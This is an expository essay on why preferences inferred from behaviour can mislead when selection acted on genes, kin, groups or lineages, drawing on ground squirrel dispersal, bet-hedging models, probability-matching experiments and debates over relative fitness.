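# Inferring individual preferences from behaviour that selection shaped for genes, kin or groups

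## Selection, preferences and the inference from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what an individual wants from what it does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, researchers in animal behaviour from foraging and mating, and engineers from the records of human choices used to train AI systems. All of them assume that an individual's behaviour serves its own ends. Evolutionary biology gives a reason to doubt this, because natural selection can spread a behaviour because it helps copies of a gene, relatives or a whole group, even if it harms the individual.

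Young male Belding's ground squirrels, burrowing rodents of the Sierra Nevada in California, leave their mother's burrow for good at about two months of age, while their sisters stay near home for life. In *Why Male Ground Squirrels Disperse*, Holekamp and Sherman reported on twelve seasons of trapping and watching, during which they handled about 5,300 animals. All of the more than 300 surviving males had left by the end of their second summer, but only 5% of the more than 250 females recaptured as two-year-olds had. Biologists call such a move natal dispersal, and Holekamp and Sherman thought its main disadvantage was probably the risk of dying on the way.

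These journeys are more dangerous for some species than for others. *Determinants of emigration and their impact on survival during dispersal* reports that foxes had a 66% chance of surviving six months on the move, against 80% for those that stayed at home, and that most of the difference was among adults. Gravel, Lai and Berteaux (2023), in *Long-term satellite tracking reveals patterns of long-distance dispersal*, followed 37 Arctic foxes on long journeys, a few of them over 6,000 km. They saw only 13 settle in a new territory, though they lost track of some of the other 24 because of collar failure. Long, Diefenbach and colleagues (2021), in *Risky movements?*, tracked 674 juvenile white-tailed deer by radio and found that dispersal did not lower survival.

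We can explain rather well why young male squirrels leave their birthplace without mentioning what they want. Apart from sex, the best predictor of departure was body mass, with a threshold at about 125 g. The males that left weighed more than those that had not yet gone, which makes hunger a less likely cause. Adults did not drive them out, since they chased young males no more than young females. The males did not find easier mating elsewhere either. Holekamp and Sherman compared birthplaces with later mating sites and found no significant difference in the density of rivals, the number of fights per copulation or the ratio of males to receptive females. Their best guess was that leaving benefits males by keeping them from mating with close kin. They watched more than 500 copulations and saw none between close relatives.

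### Fitness and the level of selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) introduces natural selection with a herd of deer. Faster deer escape predators more often, so on average they leave more offspring, which inherit some of their speed. Over the generations the herd gets faster. Fitness is the expected contribution to later generations, so a fast deer that dies in a lightning strike before breeding still had high fitness. For an individual, biologists usually count offspring; for a gene they count copies, and for a group they count either its members' offspring or the new groups it founds.

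The level of selection is the kind of thing whose differences in success explain why a trait spread. For the swift deer, that is the individual, but it can also be the gene. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes a fruit fly in which a variant of the X chromosome destroys the sperm that lack it, and so spreads even though the male loses much of his sperm. Kin selection works through effects on relatives. A full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of a given gene from the same ancestor, so a gene for helping siblings can spread even when the helper loses offspring by it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that, under certain assumptions, such a gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the helper's reproductive loss, *b* is the relative's reproductive gain and *r* is their relatedness. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction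 plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

Group selection can only occur when groups differ in success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls warn others of a predator but draw attention to the caller. Silent monkeys do better than callers within a troop, but a troop with many callers may outlast a troop with few.

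The same evolutionary change often allows more than one of these descriptions, and a small calculation shows how. The encyclopedia gives a game in which animals meet in pairs and the payoffs are offspring of the same type as the parent. Two altruists get 11 each and two selfish animals get 5 each. In a mixed pair the selfish partner gets 20 and the altruist nothing. Suppose that 100 pairs form: 40 of altruists, 40 of selfish animals and 20 mixed. Counting by individuals, the average altruist leaves 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 offspring and the average selfish animal leaves 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. Altruists rise from 50% of the population to about 52.4%. (Had the pairs formed at random, altruists would have averaged 5.5 and selfish animals 12.5.)

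When offspring are counted by pair, altruist pairs leave 22, mixed pairs 20 and selfish pairs 10, so the differences between pairs favour altruism. Within mixed pairs, however, the selfish member leaves more offspring than the altruist. The Price equation, a general formula for splitting evolutionary change into parts, gives +1.2 for the differences between pairs and −1.0 for the differences within them. Dividing their sum, 0.2, by the average of 8.4 offspring gives the same rise of 2.4 percentage points. According to *Price's equation made clear*, the equation is now the formal foundation for the theories of both kin selection and group selection.

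Many biologists conclude that kin selection and group selection theory describe one process. Birch (2019), in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, suggests that the equivalence results may show only that two statistical formalisms agree, and leave open what causes the change. van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, rejects even the formal agreement, because some group selection is not kin selection and Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of change wrong. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies and attributed much of the disagreement to authors using similar words to answer different questions. One author asks which entity interacts with the environment as a unit, while another asks which entity has adaptations of its own, and a group may meet only one of these criteria.

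Whichever side of the dispute is right, it shows that inferring preferences from the level of selection is risky. The altruists in the 100 pairs behave the same way under both ways of counting. An observer who inferred their preferences from the level of selection would conclude that they care about the pair under one description and about their genes under the other, even though nothing about the animals had changed.

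A behaviour's maximand is the quantity it maximises, whether or not anyone wants that quantity. It might be lifetime offspring, inclusive fitness, or copies of one gene. Okasha takes the word from the evolutionary theorist Alan Grafen, who treats an organism's traits as instruments in pursuit of a maximand. Selection does not always maximise such a quantity. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites models with two interacting gene positions in which average fitness falls even though selection is the only force at work. Sickle-cell anaemia is another difficult case, because where malaria is common, selection maintains a mix of genes that leaves some people with a phenotype far from the best available. Birch advises looking for conditions under which maximisation holds and showing that a particular trait evolved under them. Any claim that a behaviour maximised a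 particular quantity therefore needs its own evidence.

### Utility functions and revealed preference

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as maximising expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, gives the example of a hungry agent choosing between apples and oranges. If it keeps taking oranges when both are available, the observer gives oranges the higher number. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from choices without asking the chooser, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Safron notes that this approach has limits, because the value of an orange changes with hunger, health and what else there is to eat, and the chooser may have false beliefs about the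 fruit.

The fox figures show how the method applies to a dangerous journey. With death valued at 0, life at home at *H* and life elsewhere at *A*, leaving has the higher expected value only if 0.66*A* is greater than 0.80*H*, that is, if *A* is more than about 1.21 times *H*. If the fox was choosing, had some grasp of the odds and acted for its own sake, then one observed departure implies that it values life elsewhere at least a fifth more than life at home. The departure is not evidence that any of these conditions were met.

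Reward inference turns this reasoning into a computation. A program receives a record of situations, options and choices, along with a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how an agent's wants produce its actions. A common model assumes that the agent picks better options more often than worse ones. The program then searches for the utility or reward function that would make the recorded choices most probable, and an engineer can use that function to predict the agent's behaviour or to build a system that acts on its behalf. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main family of these methods, works on whole sequences of actions. If the behaviour model assumes that choices serve the chooser, the program will look for a function under which they do, whether the agent is a shopper or a dispersing fox.

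### Two errors

Suppose that the observer finds nothing about the new territory that could make *A* larger than *H*. The male ground squirrels come close to this case, since food, burrows and rivals gave them no visible reason to leave. To make leaving worthwhile for the animal, the observer still has to add some benefit, and the easiest one to add is enjoyment of the journey itself. If *A* equals *H* and the odds are the fox's, a thrill worth 0.14*H* is enough. The observer then reports a taste for danger. This error can be called "invented taste". The observer credits the individual with a want whose only support is that it would make the behaviour sensible for that individual alone.

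Young male squirrels could still have a taste for danger. Around the time they leave home, they climb and dig more than their sisters, investigate strange objects (a folding footstool, in one of Holekamp and Sherman's examples) and re-emerge sooner after being frightened into a burrow. This might reflect an appetite for risk, but it might equally reflect curiosity or weaker fear, neither of which requires that danger attract the animal. Such observations are still relevant because they show how the squirrel behaves when the journey is not at stake.

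The other error, here called the "borrowed goal", starts with a correct evolutionary explanation but then treats what selection maximises as the individual's own goal. On this reading, the squirrel leaves because he wants to avoid incest or spread his genes. Biologists' shorthand encourages this error. For example, Okasha describes worker honeybees that eat other workers' eggs because they "want" the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. He defends such language as useful for reasoning about evolution, provided that an organism's traits serve a single goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. He also insists that the bee does not really want anything.

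Holekamp and Sherman's data allow a rough test of whether male squirrels themselves leave home in order to avoid mating with relatives. If they do, a male should have less reason to leave if his mother has died or he has few sisters. Yet males left at the same age whether their mother was alive or dead, and the sex ratio of the litter made no significant difference. This counts against the males having such a goal but doesn't rule it out, since a squirrel that had the goal but could not keep track of its family would behave the same way.

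These errors would also mislead anyone trying to help the animal. A keeper who thought the squirrel liked danger might put hazards in its cage, and one who thought it wanted descendants might supply unrelated mates. A keeper who believed neither could give the squirrel more room and see whether it used the space.

### The question

Suppose a behaviour B spread because it maximised a quantity M at some level of selection. What does this imply about the utility function U of the individual that shows B?

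Selection for B is compatible with three possibilities. U might equal M. U might instead rank highly something that accompanied M in the past, such as roaming once the body is heavy enough. Or B might be close to a reflex, in which case U need not contain anything that corresponds to it. M and U can differ even in the squirrel's case, where the likely benefit goes to the male's own offspring. They can differ more at the level of the gene or the group, because M can then rise while the individual's own survival and reproduction suffer.

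The selective history of a behaviour also affects how much an observer can infer from it. A behaviour is evidence for a want to the extent that it is more probable with the want than without it. If selection would have produced the behaviour either way, the two probabilities move closer together and the evidence weakens. Departure in male ground squirrels is an extreme example. All the surviving males leave, so an observer cannot use the fact that one has left to distinguish between males with different wants. Holekamp and Sherman met the same obstacle when they asked whether leaving spared males some competition for mates, because no males had stayed behind for comparison. The age of departure did vary, and an observer has to look for the individual's own wants in that kind of variation, by examining what hastens, delays or stops the behaviour.

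## Shared risk: choices that help a lineage and cost the individual

Much selected behaviour varies between individuals, unlike the departure of male ground squirrels, but this variation can also mislead an observer. When the same weather determines how well a whole generation does, selection can favour a lineage whose members sometimes make the worse choice.

### A choice of nest site

Suppose each animal in a population nests once in its life, either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has one kind of weather, sun with probability 0.8 or rain with probability 0.2, and no animal can foresee it. In sun, a valley nest yields 3 offspring and a plateau nest yields none, because the plateau is too hot and dry. In rain, the valley floods, so a valley nest yields none and a plateau nest yields 3. An animal that cared only about its own offspring would always choose the valley, where it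 would leave 2.4 offspring on average.

This example uses a model by the legal scholar Thomas Brennan and the economist Andrew Lo. *The Origin of Behavior* (2011) proposed it as a common origin for several puzzling habits of choice, and *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) added the nests and the weather. Every animal has a fixed probability *f* of choosing the valley and passes the same *f* on to all its offspring. It does not learn and needs no nervous system, so the arithmetic would also hold for plants, or for copies of an AI agent that succeed or fail together.

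All the animals with the same *f* form a lineage. If the lineage is large, a share *f* of its members nests in the valley, so a sunny generation multiplies its size by 3*f* and a rainy one multiplies it by 3(1 − *f*). In the long run about 80% of generations are sunny. With *p* = 0.8, the average logarithm of growth per generation therefore settles at

log 3 + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

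The first term is the same for every *f*, so only the other two matter. Their slope, *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), falls as *f* rises and is zero at *f* = *p*, so the maximum is there. The growth-optimal lineage, the one with the highest long-run growth rate, therefore sends 80% of its members to the valley and 20% to the plateau. It grows by a factor of 3 × 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 1.82, per generation.

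The effect is visible after five generations. Suppose three lineages each start with 1,000 animals and live through four sunny generations and one rainy one. The 80/20 lineage multiplies by 2.4 four times and by 0.6 once, which leaves about 19,900 animals. A lineage that splits evenly multiplies by 1.5 whatever the weather and reaches about 7,600. The lineage that always nests in the valley can reach 81,000 before the rain wipes it out.

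Brennan and Lo's 2012 simulation shows that a strategy can look best for many generations before it wipes out the lineage that uses it. They set the chance of sun at 75% and started five lineages with 10 animals each. After 13 generations, the lineage that always chose the valley had almost 16 million members, and the one that chose it 75% of the time had 31,149. It rained in generation 14, and the lineage that always chose the valley died out. By generation 25, the 75% lineage had about 174 million members, and a lineage that chose the valley 90% of the time had about 7 million.

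Each member of the growth-optimal lineage leaves fewer offspring on average than it would by always choosing the site that is more often right. In the 80/20 case, it nests in the right place with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it averages 2.04 offspring instead of 2.4. Brennan and Lo call such behaviour a primitive version of altruism, though biologists dispute whether shared risk of this kind amounts to group selection.

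A lineage can lose even when its members have more offspring on average. After 20 generations, averaged over all possible histories, the all-valley lineage is about 40 million times its starting size and the 80/20 lineage about 1.6 million times. But the all-valley average comes entirely from the 1.2% of histories in which it never rained. In all the others, that lineage has died out. A population lives through only one history, and if that history is long, rain is practically certain.

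An observer who assumed that these animals chose for their own sake would find the plateau nests hard to explain. A self-interested animal has no reason to choose each site some of the time unless it values the two equally. Because the valley is the right choice four times as often, the observer would have to conclude, wrongly, that success in rain is worth four times as much to the animal as success in sun.

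An animal's own wants may be easier to infer when it can predict the weather well. If every member of the lineage knew the weather in advance, choosing correctly would benefit the individual and triple the lineage in each generation. Under shared risk, the interests of the individual and the lineage diverge only to the extent that the weather is unpredictable. An animal that nests on the plateau when it can see rain coming, and in the valley otherwise, gives some evidence that it wants a nest that succeeds. One that ignores signs of rain may simply be following an inherited habit of mixing nest sites.

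### Separate weather for each animal

The result depends on the risk being shared, meaning that it affects all individuals in a generation alike. Economists call this aggregate or systematic risk, and biologists call it environmental stochasticity. Independent risk, which falls on each individual separately, is called idiosyncratic risk in economics and demographic stochasticity in biology. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives a harsh winter as a typical shared risk and predation as a risk that may be independent. He expects most real cases to lie between the two extremes.

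If each nest has its own weather, still sunny with probability 0.8, then close to 80% of the nests in a large lineage have sun each generation, whichever sites the members chose. The lineage multiplies by 3 × (0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)) each generation, which rises linearly with *f*, so the lineage grows fastest when its members always choose the valley.

| Share of members choosing the valley | Growth with shared weather | Growth with separate weather | Each member's chance of success |
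|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.82 | 2.04 | 68% |
| 90% | 1.74 | 2.22 | 74% |
| 100% | extinction | 2.40 | 80% |

When each animal faces its own weather, selection favours the choice an animal would make if it wanted offspring of its own. An observer who inferred that desire from its behaviour could be wrong about its motive but would still predict its choices correctly.

Mixing also depends on how many offspring a wrong choice yields. Suppose the weather is shared again, but a nest in the wrong place yields 0.5 offspring instead of none. The growth-optimal share in the valley rises from 80% to 92%. Once a wrong choice yields at least a quarter as much as a right one, always choosing the valley is best for the lineage too. Brennan and Lo therefore expect exact matching only in some environments, and they suggest this may be why experimenters find it inconsistently.

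A lineage can also reach the right proportions in more than one way. Every member might choose at random, the coin-flipping that Cooper and Kaplan described in 1982 and that Grafen later redescribed as each animal maximising a quantity of its own. Or the members might have firm but different preferences. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives a case in which a safe option yields 1 offspring, while a risky option yields 4 or 0.25 with equal probability, and everyone who takes the risk in a given generation gets the same result. If everyone takes the safe option, the population does not grow. If everyone takes the risky one, it does not grow over time either, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. If half the population takes each, it multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and by 0.625 in bad ones, which averages out to a factor of 1.25 per generation.

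Heller and Nehama found that selection could bring a population close to the best possible growth by giving individuals different degrees of risk aversion. In their simulations, a population with attitudes spread evenly from indifference to risk to fairly strong caution achieved 99.85% of the maximum. Each individual's preferences can be inferred from its behaviour here, because individuals really do differ in their attitudes to risk. But it would be a mistake to assume that each individual's attitude suits its own circumstances, since the population grew well because attitudes varied.

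### The geometric mean and Robson's gambles

The nest example is a case of the geometric mean principle. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. When risk is shared and each generation's outcome is independent of the last, the type with the highest geometric mean number of offspring eventually takes over. Okasha compares a type that always leaves 5 offspring with one whose members all leave 9 or all leave 1, with equal probability. Both average 5, but the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is only 3, so the steady type takes over. If the risk were instead independent for each member of the variable type, the two types would be equally fit in a large population.

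Biologists use the term bet-hedging for a strategy that makes a lineage's success steadier across generations but lower on average. In 1977 the population geneticist John Gillespie gave two approximate formulas for how variability in offspring number reduces fitness. Under shared risk, a type's fitness is roughly its mean number of offspring minus half the variance. Under independent risk, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by the population size *N*. For example, a type that leaves 1.2 or 0.8 offspring with equal probability has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. Shared risk lowers its fitness to 0.98, while independent risk in a population of 1,000 lowers it only to 0.99996. The formulas work when offspring numbers vary modestly around one. They fail for a type that leaves 9 or 1 with equal probability, for which the shared-risk formula gives an impossible fitness of −3.

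Animals also avoid variable rewards for a reason that has nothing to do with lineages. If a second meal adds fewer offspring than the first, a steady supply of food gives an animal more offspring on average than an erratic one with the same mean. Okasha stresses that this diminishing return and the penalty on variance are logically independent. Caution that comes from diminishing returns benefits the cautious animal, while bet-hedging leaves it worse off. An observer cannot tell which is at work just by watching an animal choose the steady food source.

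In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson devised a pair of gambles that set the individual's interest against its lineage's even more starkly. In the common draw, a single coin flip determines whether every member of the population leaves 9 offspring or every member leaves 1. In the separate flips, each member flips its own coin and leaves 8.5 offspring or 1. An individual that prefers more offspring to fewer should take the common draw, because it has the same odds and worst outcome but a better best outcome.

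Selection nevertheless favours the separate flips. A large population that flips separately averages close to 4.75 offspring per member each generation, so its log growth per generation is about log 4.75. Under the common draw, average log growth is half of log 9, or log 3. Over ten generations with five good draws, the common draw multiplies a lineage by 59,049, while separate flips multiply it by about 5.8 million.

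Both gambles give an even chance of 1 offspring, so an observer who recorded only each individual's odds would conclude, absurdly, that an animal that picks the separate flips prefers 8.5 offspring to 9. The record would omit who else shares the draw, which explains the choice.

More data of the same kind would not help. Okasha shows that an animal will choose as selection favours if it maximises its expected number of offspring when all risk is independent, or the expected logarithm of that number when all risk is shared. When the two kinds of risk occur together, no utility function that depends only on the animal's own number of offspring produces the choices that selection favours, because the same odds for the individual can mean fast or slow growth for the lineage.

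Shared risk might have affected human patience. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, consider a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of striking in any year and leaves 3% of the population alive. It adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points a year (0.01 × log 0.03 ≈ −0.035). On their figures, selection could produce people who discount the future by 5.5% a year while their yearly risk of dying is about 3%. An observer would call these people more impatient than their own mortality warrants. The observer would be right about what they want, since selection in this model works by changing their preferences, but would be wrong to assume that the impatience serves them.

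### How far the result reaches

Real animals make many choices in a lifetime, which weakens the case for bet-hedging. Suppose an animal nests ten times, the weather is independent each time, and its lifetime success is the total of its broods. If it always chooses the valley, it fails completely only when it rains all ten times, which happens about once in ten million lifetimes, so there is hardly any reason for its lineage to mix choices.

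Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, tested this kind of effect by simulation. The simulated animals chose between a safe option worth 1.8 and a risky one worth 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, which gave the risky option a slightly higher average of 2. Populations of up to 5,000 evolved for 2,000 seasons, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. Haaland and colleagues varied how strongly the animals' luck was correlated and whether they made one, two, five or ten decisions before reproducing.

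When luck was fully shared and each animal decided only once, the populations evolved to choose the safe option, even though it gave lower average success. When each animal made ten decisions, they chose the risky option nearly every time, however closely their luck was linked. When the correlation in luck between animals was 0.25 or less, they chose the risky option regardless of the number of decisions, even though about half the animals had hardly any offspring when each decided only once.

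In a further model, the animals' energy reserves varied, so a hungry animal could gain by gambling. The safe option did well only when animals made just one or two decisions per lifetime and both reserves and luck were strongly correlated across animals. Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging probably has little to do with everyday foraging but could matter for rare decisions, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay. An animal's choice among food patches is therefore probably a better guide to its own interests than its choice of breeding season.

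The penalty for shared risk also depends on the timing of reproduction. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Robatto and Szentes in which individuals of all ages reproduce continuously, at a rate that depends on the current state of the environment. If the rate is *r*₁ half the time and *r*₂ the other half, the population grows at the ordinary average of the two, and shared risk carries no penalty. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the difference between shared and independent risk generally returns once fertility or mortality depends on age. A delay before individuals can breed has roughly the same effect as the separate generations in the nest example. Humans and most animals have such a delay, so shared risk should still generally carry a penalty for them.

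Newer simulations seem to point the opposite way. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, let strategies with different attitudes to risk compete over 100 generations in each of 10,000 environments. When 15 strategies competed, a risk-neutral one did best if choices were fairly precise, and a risk-seeking one did best if they were noisy. When 1,000 competed, the winners were mostly risk-seeking.

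However, these simulations did not test shared risk. Wu and Pulcu gave each strategy the expected value of its choices rather than the outcome of a draw, so luck in the draws could not affect reproduction. The risk-seeking strategies seem to have won because they made fewer mistakes. The best one valued a reward by raising it to the power 1.88, which turns rewards of 50 and 100 into about 1,600 and 5,800. This widens the gap between good and bad options, and agents in the model err less often when the gap is large. The winner was better than its risk-neutral rival at avoiding options with lower expected value. Risk-seeking also did not increase reliably with the number of competitors (*p* = 0.40). The agents' apparent preference for risk may be little more than a correction for noise in their choices.

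### Guessing experiments

Probability matching is a human habit that resembles the behaviour of the 80/20 lineage. In a typical experiment, a participant guesses the results of repeated tosses of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, always guessing heads is right 80% of the time. Many people instead guess heads on about 80% of the tosses and tails on the rest, which makes them right only 68% of the time. Brennan and Lo cite a 1951 experiment by Grant, Hake and Hornseth as one of the earliest to document the habit, and report that researchers in 2007 still described it as a striking violation of rational choice theory. They also say that experimenters have seen it in thousands of people from many places, and their 2012 paper adds ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates to the list.

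Brennan and Lo think probability matching is so widespread because selection under shared risk produced it long ago. Their model's probabilities agree exactly with matching, but each animal in the model inherits a fixed probability and never adjusts it, so a lineage adapted to 80% sun would go on choosing 80/20 when the odds changed. People in guessing experiments match the bias of whatever coin the experimenter gives them, and they can do this only by learning that bias. For selection to explain this, it would have had to favour a general rule for learning the odds and then matching them, which the basic model does not include.

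The other gap concerns the number of decisions. A participant makes many small guesses and the winnings add up. Haaland and colleagues found that bet-hedging lost its advantage under these conditions. The habit may have evolved for rare and dangerous choices and carried over to trivial ones, but that explanation needs evidence beyond the fact that people match.

Matching also has explanations that don't involve lineages. People may look for patterns, and since any believable pattern in the tosses would contain about 80% heads, their guesses will too. They may learn slowly and still be trying out both answers when the experiment ends. Or the stakes may be too low for them to care. At ten cents per correct guess, matching costs only $1.20 over 100 tosses, and a bored participant might give that up for some variety.

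These explanations make different predictions about when matching should decline.

| Explanation | What should reduce matching |
|---|---|
| Search for patterns | Convincing evidence that the tosses are random |
| Slow learning | More tosses and clearer feedback |
| Low stakes | Higher pay for each correct guess |
| Selection under shared risk | A separate draw for each person, or a payoff for wrong guesses |

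A consolation prize would make an especially useful test. Suppose a correct guess pays $1 and a wrong one pays 50 cents, which halves the cost of a mistake. If people match because the stakes are low, they should match more. If they follow a rule that selection shaped under shared risk, and the rule responds to money as it once did to offspring, they should match less, because a wrong guess now pays more than a quarter as much as a right one. A null result would be harder to interpret, since an evolved rule might not respond to money at all.

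The explanations can also be true together, because selection might have favoured pattern-seeking or a slow learning rate. But they suggest different wants. The pattern-seeker hopes to get every toss right, the slow learner wants correct guesses but does not yet know how to get them, and the bored participant wants some variety. An observer who treated the guesses as a self-interested choice between two equally good options would infer that the participant cares four times as much about being right on tails as on heads, which is false under all of these explanations, including Brennan and Lo's.

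### Do people fear shared risk more?

A more direct test is whether people take fewer risks when others share their luck. Robson and Robalino report an experiment that Oprea and Robalino published in 2024. Each participant stacked between 0 and 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. Participants earned a fixed amount per box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. Participants who played alone stacked 19.5 on average.

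In one variant, the participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and a single laser determined the payoffs of all 31. The participant's own odds were unchanged, yet people took slightly less risk. Oprea and Robalino describe attitudes to risk with an exponent that is 1 for a person indifferent to risk and lower for a cautious person. It averaged 0.738 when people played alone and fell by 0.0118 when they shared a laser, which corresponds to roughly a fifth of a box. Robson and Robalino note that the change is statistically significant and similar in size to the difference researchers find between men and women.

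People might have held back just because they felt responsible for the others. Oprea and Robalino therefore ran another variant in which participants saw 30 other stacks and faced the same laser, but chose only for themselves. They again took less risk than when alone, so responsibility cannot be the whole explanation. To check for imitation, the experimenters then hung the participant's stack from the ceiling, so that a shot that hit the others would tend to miss it. The extra caution disappeared, and people took slightly more risk than when alone, though the difference was not significant.

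This is good evidence that linked payoffs can change people's choices even when their own odds stay the same. It is weaker evidence that selection on lineages caused the change, because the evolutionary theory concerns risks that a large population shares, and 31 people in a laboratory are only a tiny fraction of such a population. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may apply a rule of thumb that evolved for risks shared across a population.

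Other experiments fit the theory less well. *Insurance demand and social comparison* (Friedl, Lima de Miranda and Schmidt, 2014) reports an experiment on how much people would pay to insure against a loss. On average, participants offered significantly more when the risks were independent than when they were correlated. A stronger fear of shared risk should have produced the opposite result. Friedl and colleagues argue that people compare themselves with others, so a loss hurts less when others suffer it too. They suggest that this may be why few people insure against natural disasters while many buy extended warranties.

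In *Risk attitudes in a social context*, Rohde and Rohde (2011) had 121 students in Maastricht make 40 choices each, in groups of 11. In some questions the students chose only their own lottery, while the experimenters varied what the ten others received. Sometimes the others got the same payoff as the chooser, and sometimes each drew separately from the same lottery. The others' lotteries affected the students' choices less than Rohde and Rohde had expected.

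In other questions the students chose for the rest of the group. They could give each of the ten others a separate 30% chance of €20, with €10 otherwise, or give €20 to exactly three of the ten, picked at random, and €10 to the rest. The students clearly preferred separate chances. Rohde and Rohde read this as a preference for independent over correlated risks, but it does not support the evolutionary theory. Awarding exactly three prizes fixes the group's total at €130, while separate chances let it vary by about €14 either way. A preference shaped by selection for steady group growth would favour the fixed total. The students may instead have thought it fairer for each person's chance to be independent of everyone else's luck.

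The same person could also have both a dislike of falling behind others, which makes a common loss easier to bear, and an evolved, growth-optimal fear of shared risk, which makes it worse. If the two partly cancel out, a small average effect like the fifth of a box could hide larger effects in opposite directions.

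## Can the individual be redescribed as the maximiser?

An animal in the 80/20 lineage averages 2.04 offspring, though it could average 2.4 by always nesting in the valley. Theorists agree that its lineage wins in the long run, but disagree about whether the animal is making a sacrifice, behaving irrationally, or doing the best it can for itself on the right measure of success.

### Coin-flipping altruism

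W. S. Cooper and Robert Kaplan proposed in 1982 that selection can favour animals whose traits depend on chance. Cooper's *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (2013) explains the idea with rabbits that live where snow covers the dark ground in half the winters. The rabbits cannot foresee the weather. An all-white population triples in a snowy winter and holds steady in a snowless one, while an all-dark population holds steady in a snowy winter and doubles in a snowless one. White rabbits therefore leave 2 descendants on average and dark ones 1.5, but a mixed population can grow faster than an all-white one. Over five snowy and five snowless winters, an all-white population multiplies by 243, and one that starts every winter 75% white multiplies by 298.

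Ordinary inheritance could hardly keep the mix at 75%, because each winter would leave more rabbits of the favoured colour. Cooper suggests instead that every rabbit carries the same genes and that some random event in its development makes it white with probability 75%. The event has to be independent for each rabbit, because if they all took their colour from one shared cue, such as the weather on a particular day, they would all match and the benefit would vanish.

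Cooper calls the dark rabbits "the losers of a forced gamble" and calls the arrangement coin-flipping altruism. This would be an unusual kind of altruism because it needs no kinship, reciprocity or group selection.

Cooper (1989), in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice*, pointed out that the fittest behaviour is sometimes to bet on one event while knowing that another is more probable, which classical decision theory counts as irrational. On one interpretation, he suggested, decision theory is wrong or at least incomplete, and evolutionary theory should supply a more general account of rational choice.

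This interpretation assumes that a rational agent aims at evolutionary success, but decision theory takes an agent's goals as given. If an animal wants living young of its own, nesting in the valley is the rational choice, and the later extinction of its lineage does not show that it reasoned badly. A planner who chose one rule for the whole lineage and wanted the fastest growth would pick 80/20, which would also be classically rational.

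### Success relative to the population

Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, replied that no individual is making a sacrifice. He argues that long-run success depends on an animal's share of the next generation, and one offspring is a larger share when there are few others. One offspring is 10% of a population of ten, while a thousand offspring are only 0.1% of a population of a million. He therefore measures success by relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average in the same conditions.

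In the 80/20 population, the nest example then looks like this:

| | Sun (probability 0.8) | Rain (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring from a valley nest | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Offspring from a plateau nest | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Population average | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| Relative fitness of a valley nest | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative fitness of a plateau nest | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A plateau nest rarely succeeds, but when it does, most other animals have failed. These effects cancel when 80% of the population nests in the valley, giving both nest sites an expected relative fitness of 1 (0.8 × 1/0.8 for the valley and 0.2 × 1/0.2 for the plateau). If 90% nested in the valley, a valley nest would have an expected relative fitness of 0.89 and a plateau nest 2, so selection would favour the plateau. If only 70% did, the figures would be 1.14 and 0.67. 80% is the only proportion at which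 no animal can gain by switching. Likewise, white and dark rabbits both have an expected relative fitness of 1 when 75% of the population is white.

The biologist John McNamara proved the general result in 1995. A strategy is optimal exactly when no alternative has an expected relative fitness above 1 in a population that uses that strategy. The proof assumes that if two behaviours can evolve, so can any random mixture of them. Robson's gambles show why this assumption is needed. In a population whose members each flip separately, an animal that joins the common draw has an expected relative fitness of about 1.05 (5/4.75), but a lineage that always joined it would grow more slowly in the long run. If mixing is possible, the fastest-growing lineage sends about 7% of its members into the common draw, and at that share both gambles have an expected relative fitness of 1.

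If some individuals were making a sacrifice, they should behave differently when they control the decision. Heesch and Little (2006), in *Decision-making in variable environments*, tested this in models of the annual mating flight of social insects. The same flight timing evolved whether the queen or her offspring controlled it. Some offspring had a lower expected payoff than others, but in relative terms all were equally well off, so the lower payoff need not mean that the queen was sacrificing them.

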